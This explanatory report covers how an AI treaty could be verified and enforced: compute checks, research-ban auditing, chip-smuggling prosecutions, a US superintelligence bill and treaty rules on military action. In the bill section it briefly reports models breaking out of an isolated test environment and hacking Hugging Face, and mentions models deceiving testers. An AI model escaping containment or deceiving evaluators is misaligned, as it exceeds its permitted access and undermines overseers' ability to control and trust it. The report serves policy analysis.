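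Sample recomputation checks whether a declared training run happened as described. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the data and code used between them. An inspector picks intervals at random and, for each one, starts from the earlier copy, repeats the declared steps and checks that the result approximately matches the later copy. If an operator falsified 100 of a run's 1,000 intervals, an inspector who checked 30 at random would find at least one false interval about 96% of the time, while repeating only 3% of the original computation. The operator might still invent a record that passes, so researchers need additional tests for fakes.

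Even if the record of one run is accurate, the chips may also have done undeclared work. To check for this, inspectors add up all the confirmed work and compare it with what the chips could have done in the time. The comparison is imprecise because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP might take 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is five times the draft treaty's limit for an entire run, and an inspector would have to decide whether it came from repeated calculations or from training a second, secret model.

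Chips with better built-in security could keep signed records of which program and model they ran. These records would give inspectors the clearest view of a chip's activity, since every other technical method infers it from outside. But this method relies most heavily on hardware that neither government has much reason to trust yet.

| Method | What it requires | Expected development time |
|---|---|---|
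| Reading the code | Access to the owner's secrets | None |
| Switching chips off | Proof that they stay off | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between pods | Cameras and physical inspection | Under 1 year |
| Signatures from power and data traffic | Brief access to code | Under 2 years |
| Monitoring boxes on existing chips | Brief access to the chips | 1–2 years, then about a year to make and fit them |
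| Sample recomputation | Saved records and a computer both sides trust | 1–5 years |
| Secure records built into new chips | New chip designs | 2–5 years, then time to replace old chips |

Most of these estimates date from November 2024, but the work they describe has hardly begun. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security mechanisms built into chips, and kept an older estimate of two to five years. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were getting little or no attention in early 2025. The monitoring-box approach received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, enough to buy about 130 H100 chips.

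### Checking a run without learning its secrets

A model's parameters are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. An American company would be very unlikely to give that file to a Chinese inspector to rerun the computations, and a Chinese military laboratory would be even less willing to let an American inspector see its files.

Baker and colleagues propose a small, isolated computer cluster that both sides help secure. The inspectors supply and guard the computers, so they know nobody has rigged the test. The country under inspection controls the room and every cable, radio signal and person leaving it. The country loads its records, the computers repeat a sample of the declared work, and only a short result comes out. A "pass" or "fail" result carries one bit of information, far too little to smuggle out a model.

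Both sides must also trust any device that stays in the data centre. The owner will worry that a power meter or network sensor contains a hidden transmitter, or something that could damage the chips in a crisis. The inspectors will worry that the owner has altered the device so that it always reports good behaviour. Baker and colleagues suggest a simple, public design that both governments examine before anyone builds it. The governments would then watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. The owner could keep the devices off the internet and limit how much data inspectors took away. Inspectors would return to check for tampering.

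This is harder for the computers that repeat the work, because they may need the same complicated chips as the site under inspection. China might suspect a hidden flaw in chips from an American designer, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. Inspectors could imitate a suspect chip in software on a machine they trusted, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this would take roughly 10,000 times as much computation, so it would be practical only for very small tests.

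Some AI chips already on the market offer partial secrecy through a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties encrypt their information and release it only to a program both have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test a model privately. It works when the parties broadly cooperate, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could break the current versions.

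### A declared data centre with 10,000 chips

Suppose a Chinese cloud company declares a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents and says it only runs existing chatbots for customers. At full 16-bit speed, the site could complete a forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 28 hours. It could pass 10²² FLOP, where the draft treaty starts requiring notice, in 17 minutes.

Satellite images show the cooling towers, and the electricity company confirms a steady load of about 10 MW. Both observations fit the declaration, but they would fit a training run equally well.

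Inspectors compare the chips' serial numbers with the register. If they check a random 300 of 10,000 registered chips and 100 of the 10,000 are missing, they have a 95% chance of noticing. If only 32 are missing, the chance drops to 62%, and 32 chips could complete a forbidden training run elsewhere in a year. The inspectors would do better to count every chip, then leave cameras and door controls to make sure the number stays the same.

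Next they divide the site into 78 pods with slow connections between them. The company can no longer use all its chips for one efficient training run, though any single pod could still finish a forbidden run in three months. Power meters and network sensors help detect such runs but can still miss some. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, spread over a year, would use only 0.3% of what the site can compute, so a meter accurate to 1% could miss three of them. Baker and colleagues warn that such sensors suit agreements that can tolerate significant error.

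Rerunning a sample of the computations can confirm that the chatbots produced the answers in the company's records. Signed records from secure chips could account for the rest of the computation, if engineers can build such chips. Interviews and informants can provide other evidence. A technician who knows nothing about FLOP may still notice that colleagues swap chips before each inspection or that one room is always locked.

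The same site would need nearly a year at full speed to match one of the largest runs of 2026. That would leave hardly any capacity for the chatbots it claims to run, so even crude checks should reveal the training. Compliance with the draft treaty's far lower limit is much harder to check. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at full speed for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the treaty's limit. Until the technology improves, enforcing a limit this low would mean letting inspectors read the code or turning off many of the chips.

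### Checking a ban on research

The draft treaty also forbids research that would make training more efficient, which leaves less evidence than a data centre does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that might help verify such a ban. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find all clusters this small.

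Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. A secret researcher would eventually need a big cluster to test whether an idea works at scale, and inspectors would be watching most of those clusters. They could compare the training code there with methods known before the ban. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research, even if nobody had found the laboratory. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks, though it cannot catch a government that also does its large training runs in secret.

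The small number of people capable of building frontier AI also makes a ban easier to enforce. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands. Estimates for the most essential people are far lower. A note to *Article IX* of the book version cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. Officials could plausibly keep in touch with a group of that size, and the book version would have each country set up an agency to do so.

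In an interview, an inspector would ask what a researcher had worked on since the ban and compare the answers with those of colleagues. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might supervise the interview to prevent abuse. That would protect an innocent researcher from foreign bullying, but it could silence one who wanted to report the government. Lie detectors are unlikely to show whether the answers are true, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

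Former AI companies could keep running their existing models, so inspectors would need to watch them more closely. Scher proposes permanent auditors, like the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has placed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could screen all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would keep most trade secrets from the auditors. Several employees from different departments might also have to sign regular statements that no forbidden work was going on. Requiring these statements would be cheap and would make honest employees ask questions, though it would do little against a well-organised conspiracy.

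Scher has high hopes for whistleblowers, as do Baker and colleagues. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward might tempt an engineer in a secret AI project. Money is less useful to someone whose government could imprison them, so Scher also suggests guaranteeing asylum to informants and their families. Otherwise a government could silence an engineer by threatening relatives at home. Baker and colleagues would add regular meetings in person between inspectors and staff, since an anonymous hotline is no help if the employer monitors every phone. Vladimir Pasechnik revealed a great deal about the Soviet biological weapons programme when he defected, but by then it had run for about fifteen years.

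Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. A ban that achieved this would slow progress greatly even if inspectors never found the remaining researchers. But Scher warns that officials could use the new powers to suppress legitimate research.

Automating AI research could undermine this whole approach. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few scientists, so there would be fewer people to interview or recruit as informants. Inspectors could scan what people ask models to do on monitored chips, and machines have no privacy rights. But running models takes relatively few chips, so nearly every small cluster would have to be monitored.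 Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban as well.

### Could a determined state hide?

Scher and colleagues are most confident that it could not, at least under an agreement adopted in 2025. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification in general, but they think a state could hide secret data centres too easily for verification to depend on finding them. In his 2026 paper, Scher says he is still uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban. He is an author of all three works, so they are not independent opinions. His doubts are greatest about the research that leaves the fewest physical traces.

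Baker and colleagues rely on redundancy. If six independent layers each had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 88% of the time. But sensors and network devices work only where inspectors have installed them. At a hidden site, that leaves mainly whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and three layers with the same odds would catch a violation 66% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, and the real layers would not be fully independent, since a government that used a small, carefully vetted staff would weaken all three at once.

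Koopmanschap and Barten are most doubtful about hidden sites. They say that if a state concealed its chips, nobody could rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to hide. This gap is serious because a site at the upper end could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2026. Their confidence about declared sites rests on generous assumptions, since they set aside legal and commercial obstacles and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

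Training runs will become easier to hide over time. If the computation needed for a given project keeps falling by two-thirds each year, one that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. The building that houses them would go from one with conspicuous cooling towers to one that looks like a supermarket, and then to one that looks like a shipping container. Developers are also getting better at splitting a training run among distant sites, each of which might look harmless. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold AI at a fixed level of ability indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to gain time to build defences.

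A government that violates the treaty successfully would probably do so with chips it set aside before signing. Factory inspectors would have no later purchases to notice, and the government could keep the chips on a military base. The draft treaty covers military data centres, but it gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive ones, where a state could most easily hide a secret project. It makes this exception because armed forces would otherwise refuse to join.

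## Police enforcement: an illegal laboratory, chip smuggling and a US bill

Police and courts are most useful when a person or company breaks a rule without the government's help. American authorities have recently dealt with an unlicensed laboratory and several groups of alleged chip smugglers. A bill in Congress would also have them police superintelligence.

### The Reedley laboratory

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a garden hose that should not have been there coming out of the back wall of a warehouse. City officials got a warrant and found blood and tissue samples, biological agents and 1,000 mice, according to the office of Rep. Jim Costa, the local member of Congress. Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen who also called himself David He, ran the company inside, which sold COVID-19 tests.

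The company's earlier premises in Fresno had already been inspected under a court order, after a dissatisfied customer sued in mid-2022. The inspection found refrigerators with pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers, according to *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California. Zhu then moved the business to Reedley and renamed it.

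Local officials struggled to interest the federal government. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that the FBI declined to investigate and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) hung up on city officials more than once. After Costa intervened, CDC staff came and identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents from labels on the vials. They would not test any samples, although the city offered to pay.

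The CDC told Newsweek that it had responded to requests for help and had no authority to investigate or seize samples on its own. According to the committee's report, quoted by Townhall (2023), no law appeared to stop the agency from testing unlabelled samples. Both could be right, since the CDC could test samples the city gave it without having the authority to enter the building uninvited or seize them.

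The law left a large gap. Federal grant conditions did not apply to a company that made its money selling test kits. Private laboratories must register listed pathogens, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria are not on the list. The committee complained that the CDC had ignored samples labelled as COVID even though the SARS virus is listed, but the listed virus is the one that caused the 2003 SARS epidemic, and a different virus causes COVID-19.

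Ebola is on the list, and during the clean-up workers found a freezer labelled "Ebola" with sealed silver bags inside. Holding Ebola without registration is a federal crime, but a prosecutor would have needed a test result to prove it in court. Local officials had the contents destroyed. The CDC, the FBI and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later concluded that the animals and pathogens belonged to a failed attempt to manufacture COVID tests and had posed no risk to humans. The CDC had declined to test the samples, so it is hard to see how the agencies could be so sure.

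Prosecutors built their case on the test kits instead. Federal agents arrested Zhu in October 2023 for selling misbranded medical devices and lying to the FDA, and a grand jury expanded the case to 12 counts the following August. In May 2026 a jury convicted him on all 12, most of them for fraud. He had sold more than a million tests for nearly $4 million, claiming they were American-made and FDA-authorised. The jury heard from employees he had told to lie and customers whose kits lacked basic parts. In ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026), city manager Nicole Zieba said she was still surprised that none of the convictions concerned the pathogens.

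Zhu could face close to 30 years in prison. The court has postponed his sentencing twice, most recently to 14 December 2026, and scheduled his request for a new trial for 16 November, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). His partner and co-defendant, Zhaoyan Wang, fled to China. State health officials went to the warehouse to remove the last of its contents on 9 November, nearly four years after the discovery.

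There may also have been a second site. Early in 2026 authorities searched a house in Las Vegas that they believed Zhu owned. KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026) reported that they found vials in several refrigerators and a freezer, along with containers of unknown liquids. Zhu's role there was still unresolved when the jury convicted him, according to NTD's *Chinese National Tied to Suspected Las Vegas Biolab Found Guilty* (2026).

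Nobody has shown that Zhu enhanced a pathogen. If he had, a ban on gain-of-function research would have let prosecutors charge him for it, but they would have needed the altered organism or its sequence, and records showing that someone had made it deliberately. The evidence in Reedley was mostly labels. The authorities found the laboratory because of a misplaced hose, and might have missed it if the operator had been more careful.

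### Smuggled AI chips

AI chips are easier to police than microbes because they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, carry serial numbers and do not reproduce. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most capable AI chips to China, and anyone who wilfully exports them without one can go to prison for up to 20 years.

In August 2025 prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran a small company near Los Angeles called ALX Solutions. According to the complaint, the company shipped its goods to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia but received payments from Hong Kong and mainland China, including one of $1 million. An American export officer in Singapore looked for one of the supposed customers and found no such company at the address. Agents then searched the office and the defendants' phones and found messages about sending chips to China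 through Malaysia.

Three months later, prosecutors charged four men over exports through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never sold any property. They said the group had got 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China before agents stopped two further shipments of newer chips. The 400 A100s have about the computing capacity of 126 H100s. At full speed, they could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months.

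In a much larger case in Texas, Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025 after he and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At roughly $31,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, enough to exceed the treaty's limit in a little over two days. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan".

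In the biggest case so far, prosecutors in New York charged three men in March 2026 with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. One of them was Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. The prosecutors said the company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million of them had gone to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. To satisfy auditors, the men allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a register would not have detected the swap.

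In these cases investigators usually began with a discrepancy, such as a customer that did not exist or money from an unexpected country. To get a conviction, prosecutors have to prove that the chips needed a licence, that they were going to China without one and that the defendant knew this was illegal. Shipping papers and bank records can establish the first two points. Knowledge is harder to prove, because a distributor who sells to a Malaysian company may honestly believe that the chips will stay in Malaysia. The messages on defendants' phones are therefore important evidence of what they knew.

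Most smuggling probably goes uncaught. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is very wide because the researchers had to rely on press reports, resellers' advertisements and other indirect evidence. The Texas chips would be less than 4% of the median. If all 140,000 were H100s, someone who gathered them in one place could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2026 in under a month. American enforcement abroad was limited, with a single export control officer covering South-East Asia and Australia in 2023.

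American policy has also made it less clear what the crime is. On 8 December 2025, the day prosecutors announced the Texas case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. Exporting them without a licence remained illegal, but it is harder to stigmatise smuggling a product that the government is willing to let Nvidia sell to the same country.

Instead of smuggling chips, Chinese companies could legally rent them in foreign data centres and use them over the internet. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

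When a laboratory uses chips remotely, customs officers have no shipment to inspect. Investigators would need contracts, payment records and usage records, most of them held by a foreign company, and a Chinese laboratory could rent the chips through a front company. The American government's main advantage is that data centre owners want to keep buying Nvidia chips, so many will probably check their customers carefully even before any prosecution.

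### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Export law controls who gets the chips, but an American company that owns them legally can train whatever it likes. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to change that. They presented the text on 23 September, and the Senate version is now S. 5493. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

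*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short official summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as either of two kinds of system. The first matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is broader than the usual meaning, because it includes a system that only equals people at many tasks.

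The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include the ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. That threshold is ten times the draft treaty's limit but a thirtieth of the compute used in the largest 2026 runs. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development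 and get approval before public release.

Much therefore depends on whoever staffs the department. A president who disliked AI could extend the pause indefinitely by leaving posts empty, and one who disliked the ban could quickly appoint people who would write permissive rules.

A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Making an atomic weapon without authority carries a harsher sentence of at least 25 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and work with the State Department on international agreements to ban it everywhere.

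#### What investigators would have to prove

An unauthorised run above 10²⁵ FLOP would be the easiest violation to prove. Investigators could begin with a chip order, an electricity bill or a tip from an employee, and the run's logs would record how much computation it had used. A violation defined by a model's traits would be harder to prove. The case would probably start with a test in which a model deceived someone or helped with a weapon design, and experts for each side would then argue about what the result meant. A model may, for example, deceive testers under one set of instructions but not under another.

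Del Schlangen, a contributor to the libertarian magazine Reason, argues in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. The first trait the bill lists is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and its sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen also objects that the bill defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that it bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one listed trait.

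This reading of the text seems right, and the word "possess" widens the ban further. If a freely downloadable model can deceive humans, everyone in the United States who keeps a copy might be breaking the law. The draft treaty avoids this problem by letting people keep using existing models. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs, so the sponsors may not intend such a wide ban. But a court would start with the bill's text.

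Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so an honest mistake doesn't count. But executives of AI companies have said publicly that they don't fully understand their systems, and a prosecutor could read those statements to a jury.

There is still a good reason to include recklessness. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of an isolated environment during testing and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally break into a computer, and no person at OpenAI appears to have intended this. A law that required intent would excuse most of the accidents Sanders and Casar worry about.

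#### Support and prospects

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games." The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares many of the sponsors' fears, praised them for taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

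Some people in the industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary promises based on each company's own tolerance for risk. That is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the worry that Chinese laboratories would carry on. The bill requires the government to seek agreements abroad, but the pause would begin whether or not any had been reached.

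The bill was unlikely to become law from the start, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Casar is already discussing a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, in which his party will have a majority. It would target only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. The full bill uses that term once without defining it, so a narrower version would have to specify how much AI help makes ordinary research a crime. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more government oversight of AI, could veto either bill.

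### Should research be a crime?

Supporters of criminal penalties can argue that a ban would work even if the police didn't catch everyone. A frontier training run takes hundreds of people and a great deal of borrowed money. Banks, insurers and chip suppliers avoid involvement in open felonies, and most scientists want to publish their work and tell their friends what they do. If a ban took effect tomorrow, the large American companies would almost certainly stop, since their offices and data centres are easy to find. The length of the prison term would matter less, because criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

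The case of the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui is encouraging for supporters of such bans. In November 2018 he announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. The court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, because implanting edited embryos did not become a specific crime in China until a year later. When a Russian biologist proposed editing embryos, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. But embryo editing differs from advanced AI in that most geneticists already opposed He's experiment and no government believed that its security depended on doing it first.

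The case of Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, is less encouraging. In January 2003 he reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Dozens of FBI agents investigated, and he ended up on trial. The jury cleared him of lying about the vials but convicted him on 47 other counts, three over a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania and most of the rest over money from research contracts. He went to prison for two years. Many scientists concluded that reporting a problem was dangerous.

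Criminal penalties could discourage people from reporting their own accidents, which is probably their most serious practical drawback. Safety rules for both pathogens and AI depend on such reports. A scientist may hesitate to make the 24-hour report that the US pathogen policy requires if it could send her to prison. AI companies would be similarly reluctant to disclose information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Under the Sanders bill, that finding could be evidence of a crime, and a company's lawyers would advise against letting evaluators in. Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting people who report promptly, much as aviation regulators do for pilots.

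Vagueness is also a legal problem, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't let ordinary people know what it forbids. A limit in FLOP would easily pass that test, but a ban worded as "could lead to" superintelligence might not. Supporters can reply that judges already handle difficult concepts, since murder and fraud both depend on what someone was thinking. But unlike a murderer, who knows that somebody has died, a researcher who tries a new training method may not learn for months whether it made the model better at AI research.

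Free speech protections limit how far a ban on research could go. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. After Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet, prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it into computers. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that constitutional free speech protection covers computer code, though the government could still regulate what code does. A ban on running a program on 100,000 chips would therefore be much easier to defend in court than a ban on publishing or teaching the method, which the draft treaty also calls for.

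Police would also need a lawful way to look for violations. American courts allow routine inspections without a warrant in some closely regulated businesses, such as gun shops and mines, and Congress could probably treat large data centres the same way. But to search a home or an ordinary office, police must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime, and they would have very little evidence against a person working on an idea with eight chips. The government could watch everyone's purchases and computer use to find that person, or accept that a criminal ban will mainly stop large companies.

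## Proposals to use military force against a forbidden AI project

American police can arrest a chip smuggler but have no power over a data centre that a foreign government is hiding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known proposal for dealing with such a site in March 2023. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little.

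Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down all large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computation anyone could use for training, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms improved. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

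### What Yudkowsky meant

The article also argued that diplomats should prioritize preventing extinction by AI over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger from large training runs. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to threaten nuclear attacks on countries that would not stop their research.

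Yudkowsky denied proposing this. Two days after the article, he clarified that the allies would use conventional weapons and that the nuclear risk would come from possible retaliation by the country they hit. He supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, but he wants the allies to strike even if the target has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them. VICE was wrong about who would be threatening a nuclear attack, but Yudkowsky's proposal still accepts the risk of one.

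Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he wrote that "a conventional missile will do quite well". In a comment on the piece, a reader recalled that he had once, speaking off the cuff, imagined the United States and China signing a treaty that involved using nuclear weapons. Another reader replied with Yudkowsky's retraction, in which he apologised for the example and said he did not endorse it as a policy.

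Yudkowsky wrote the 2026 essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He rejects violence by individuals, arguing that nobody can predict a lone attacker, whereas people can learn what the law forbids and avoid its penalties by obeying. He also thinks such attacks are useless, because if one company closed, its researchers would join others, and those companies would buy the chips it no longer needed. *You Can't Trust Violence* also distinguishes private attacks from enforcement by the state. Its author once warned AI companies about an activist who had hinted at violence.

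The comparison with ordinary law works less well for an air strike. Taxpayers can avoid prison by paying what they owe, but a strike on a secret data centre could kill a family living beside it even if they had obeyed every rule. Yudkowsky wrote that enforcing a treaty might mean "sanctions that will starve families, or a shooting war", and invited critics to argue that the ban was not worth such harm. He discusses the use of force openly because he thinks wars often start when one government misjudges what another will fight over.

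### From complaint to attack in the draft treaty

MIRI's two draft treaties turn the proposal into a procedure. It begins when one member suspects another of a violation.

| Step | Time allowed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, copied to the Director-General and the council | No deadline | Any member |
| Acknowledgement | 36 hours | The suspected government |
| Explanation | 5 days | The suspected government |
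| Approval of a challenge inspection | In the book version, a vote if 24 hours pass without consensus | A majority of the council in the book version, consensus in the November version |
| Access to the site | 24 hours after the council calls for the inspection | The suspected government must grant it |
| Penalties | No deadline | The council |
| Protective action | No deadline | Any member |

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, gives a government ten days to answer a request for clarification, and *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that even five days may be too long for AI. While inspectors wait for access, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, so the technical staff would keep lists of acceptable inspectors ready. A country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections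 a year unless the council changes the number.

The drafts make challenge inspections easier to block than their model, the chemical convention, does. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The book version instead requires a majority in favour, and the November version would let either the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory.

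If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the government to give up chips or call for sanctions. It can also recommend protective action, the drafts' name for sabotage, seizure or military attack to stop a forbidden AI project. The article on protective action sets these conditions:

- There must be credible evidence that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to start.
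- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, members must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The attacker must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- It may not use the attack to change a government, take resources or annex territory.
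- It must publish a statement, as soon as security permits, that explains the purpose, names the targets and says what would end the action.
- It must stop once officials certify that the forbidden work has ended, the other side verifiably gives up or destroys the equipment, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.
- The council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise an attacker that broke these rules.

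Any single member may decide that the conditions are met and attack without the council's recommendation. In the November version, the United States would therefore need China's agreement to inspect a Chinese data centre but could bomb it without any other country's agreement. The council would review the attack afterwards, but it works by consensus, so the United States could block a finding against itself. In the book version, a majority could condemn the attack, and the council would report to all the members.

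Scher and colleagues describe force more vaguely in the main body of the November report, where governments may use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a forbidden project. The treaty text in the appendix explicitly mentions military action and is nearly identical to the book version. The drafters acknowledge that many agreements leave such threats unstated, but they prefer to write them down because they think the threat is central to deterring violations, and because other governments can hold an attacker to written conditions.

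### The procedure against a three-day training run

If a treaty member hid 10,000 H100-equivalents and ran them at a realistic 40% of full speed, it would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 70 hours.

If another government complains when the run begins, the suspect has until the end of the fifth day to explain itself. The council spends the sixth day seeking consensus and then votes, and inspectors enter at the end of the seventh. By then the cluster has performed 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The wording doesn't make clear whether the five days start at the acknowledgement. If they do, the inspectors could arrive a day and a half later.

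The accuser could save time by skipping the complaint, because both drafts let the council order an inspection based on intelligence alone. Under the book version, inspectors could then enter within two days. By then the cluster would have performed about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and the run would still be within the legal size limit. This would require an intelligence agency to notice the run in its first hour and the council to vote on time.

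An attack after the training run would achieve much less, because training produces a file that can be copied. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up one terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send that to another city in under 14 minutes, and searching cars at the gate would not prevent this. Missiles could destroy the chips and prevent the next run at that site, but any copies of the model stored elsewhere would survive.

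The hidden cluster itself therefore has to trigger action, before the training run is finished and preferably before it starts. A government would probably need months to gather 10,000 chips and install their power and cooling, which leaves ample time for a procedure that takes a week. The drafts allow action at this stage because they forbid undeclared clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and the article on protective action covers violations of that rule if the purpose is to develop superintelligence.

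Earlier action would rest on weaker evidence of that purpose, because a secret cluster might run existing chatbots for an army or simulate nuclear weapons. The book version presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits is guilty, but this presumption does not mention hidden chips. A government that had found a cluster but no forbidden run would still have to show what the cluster was for. The drafters could extend the presumption to hidden chips, but this would allow an attack on a site that had never trained anything.

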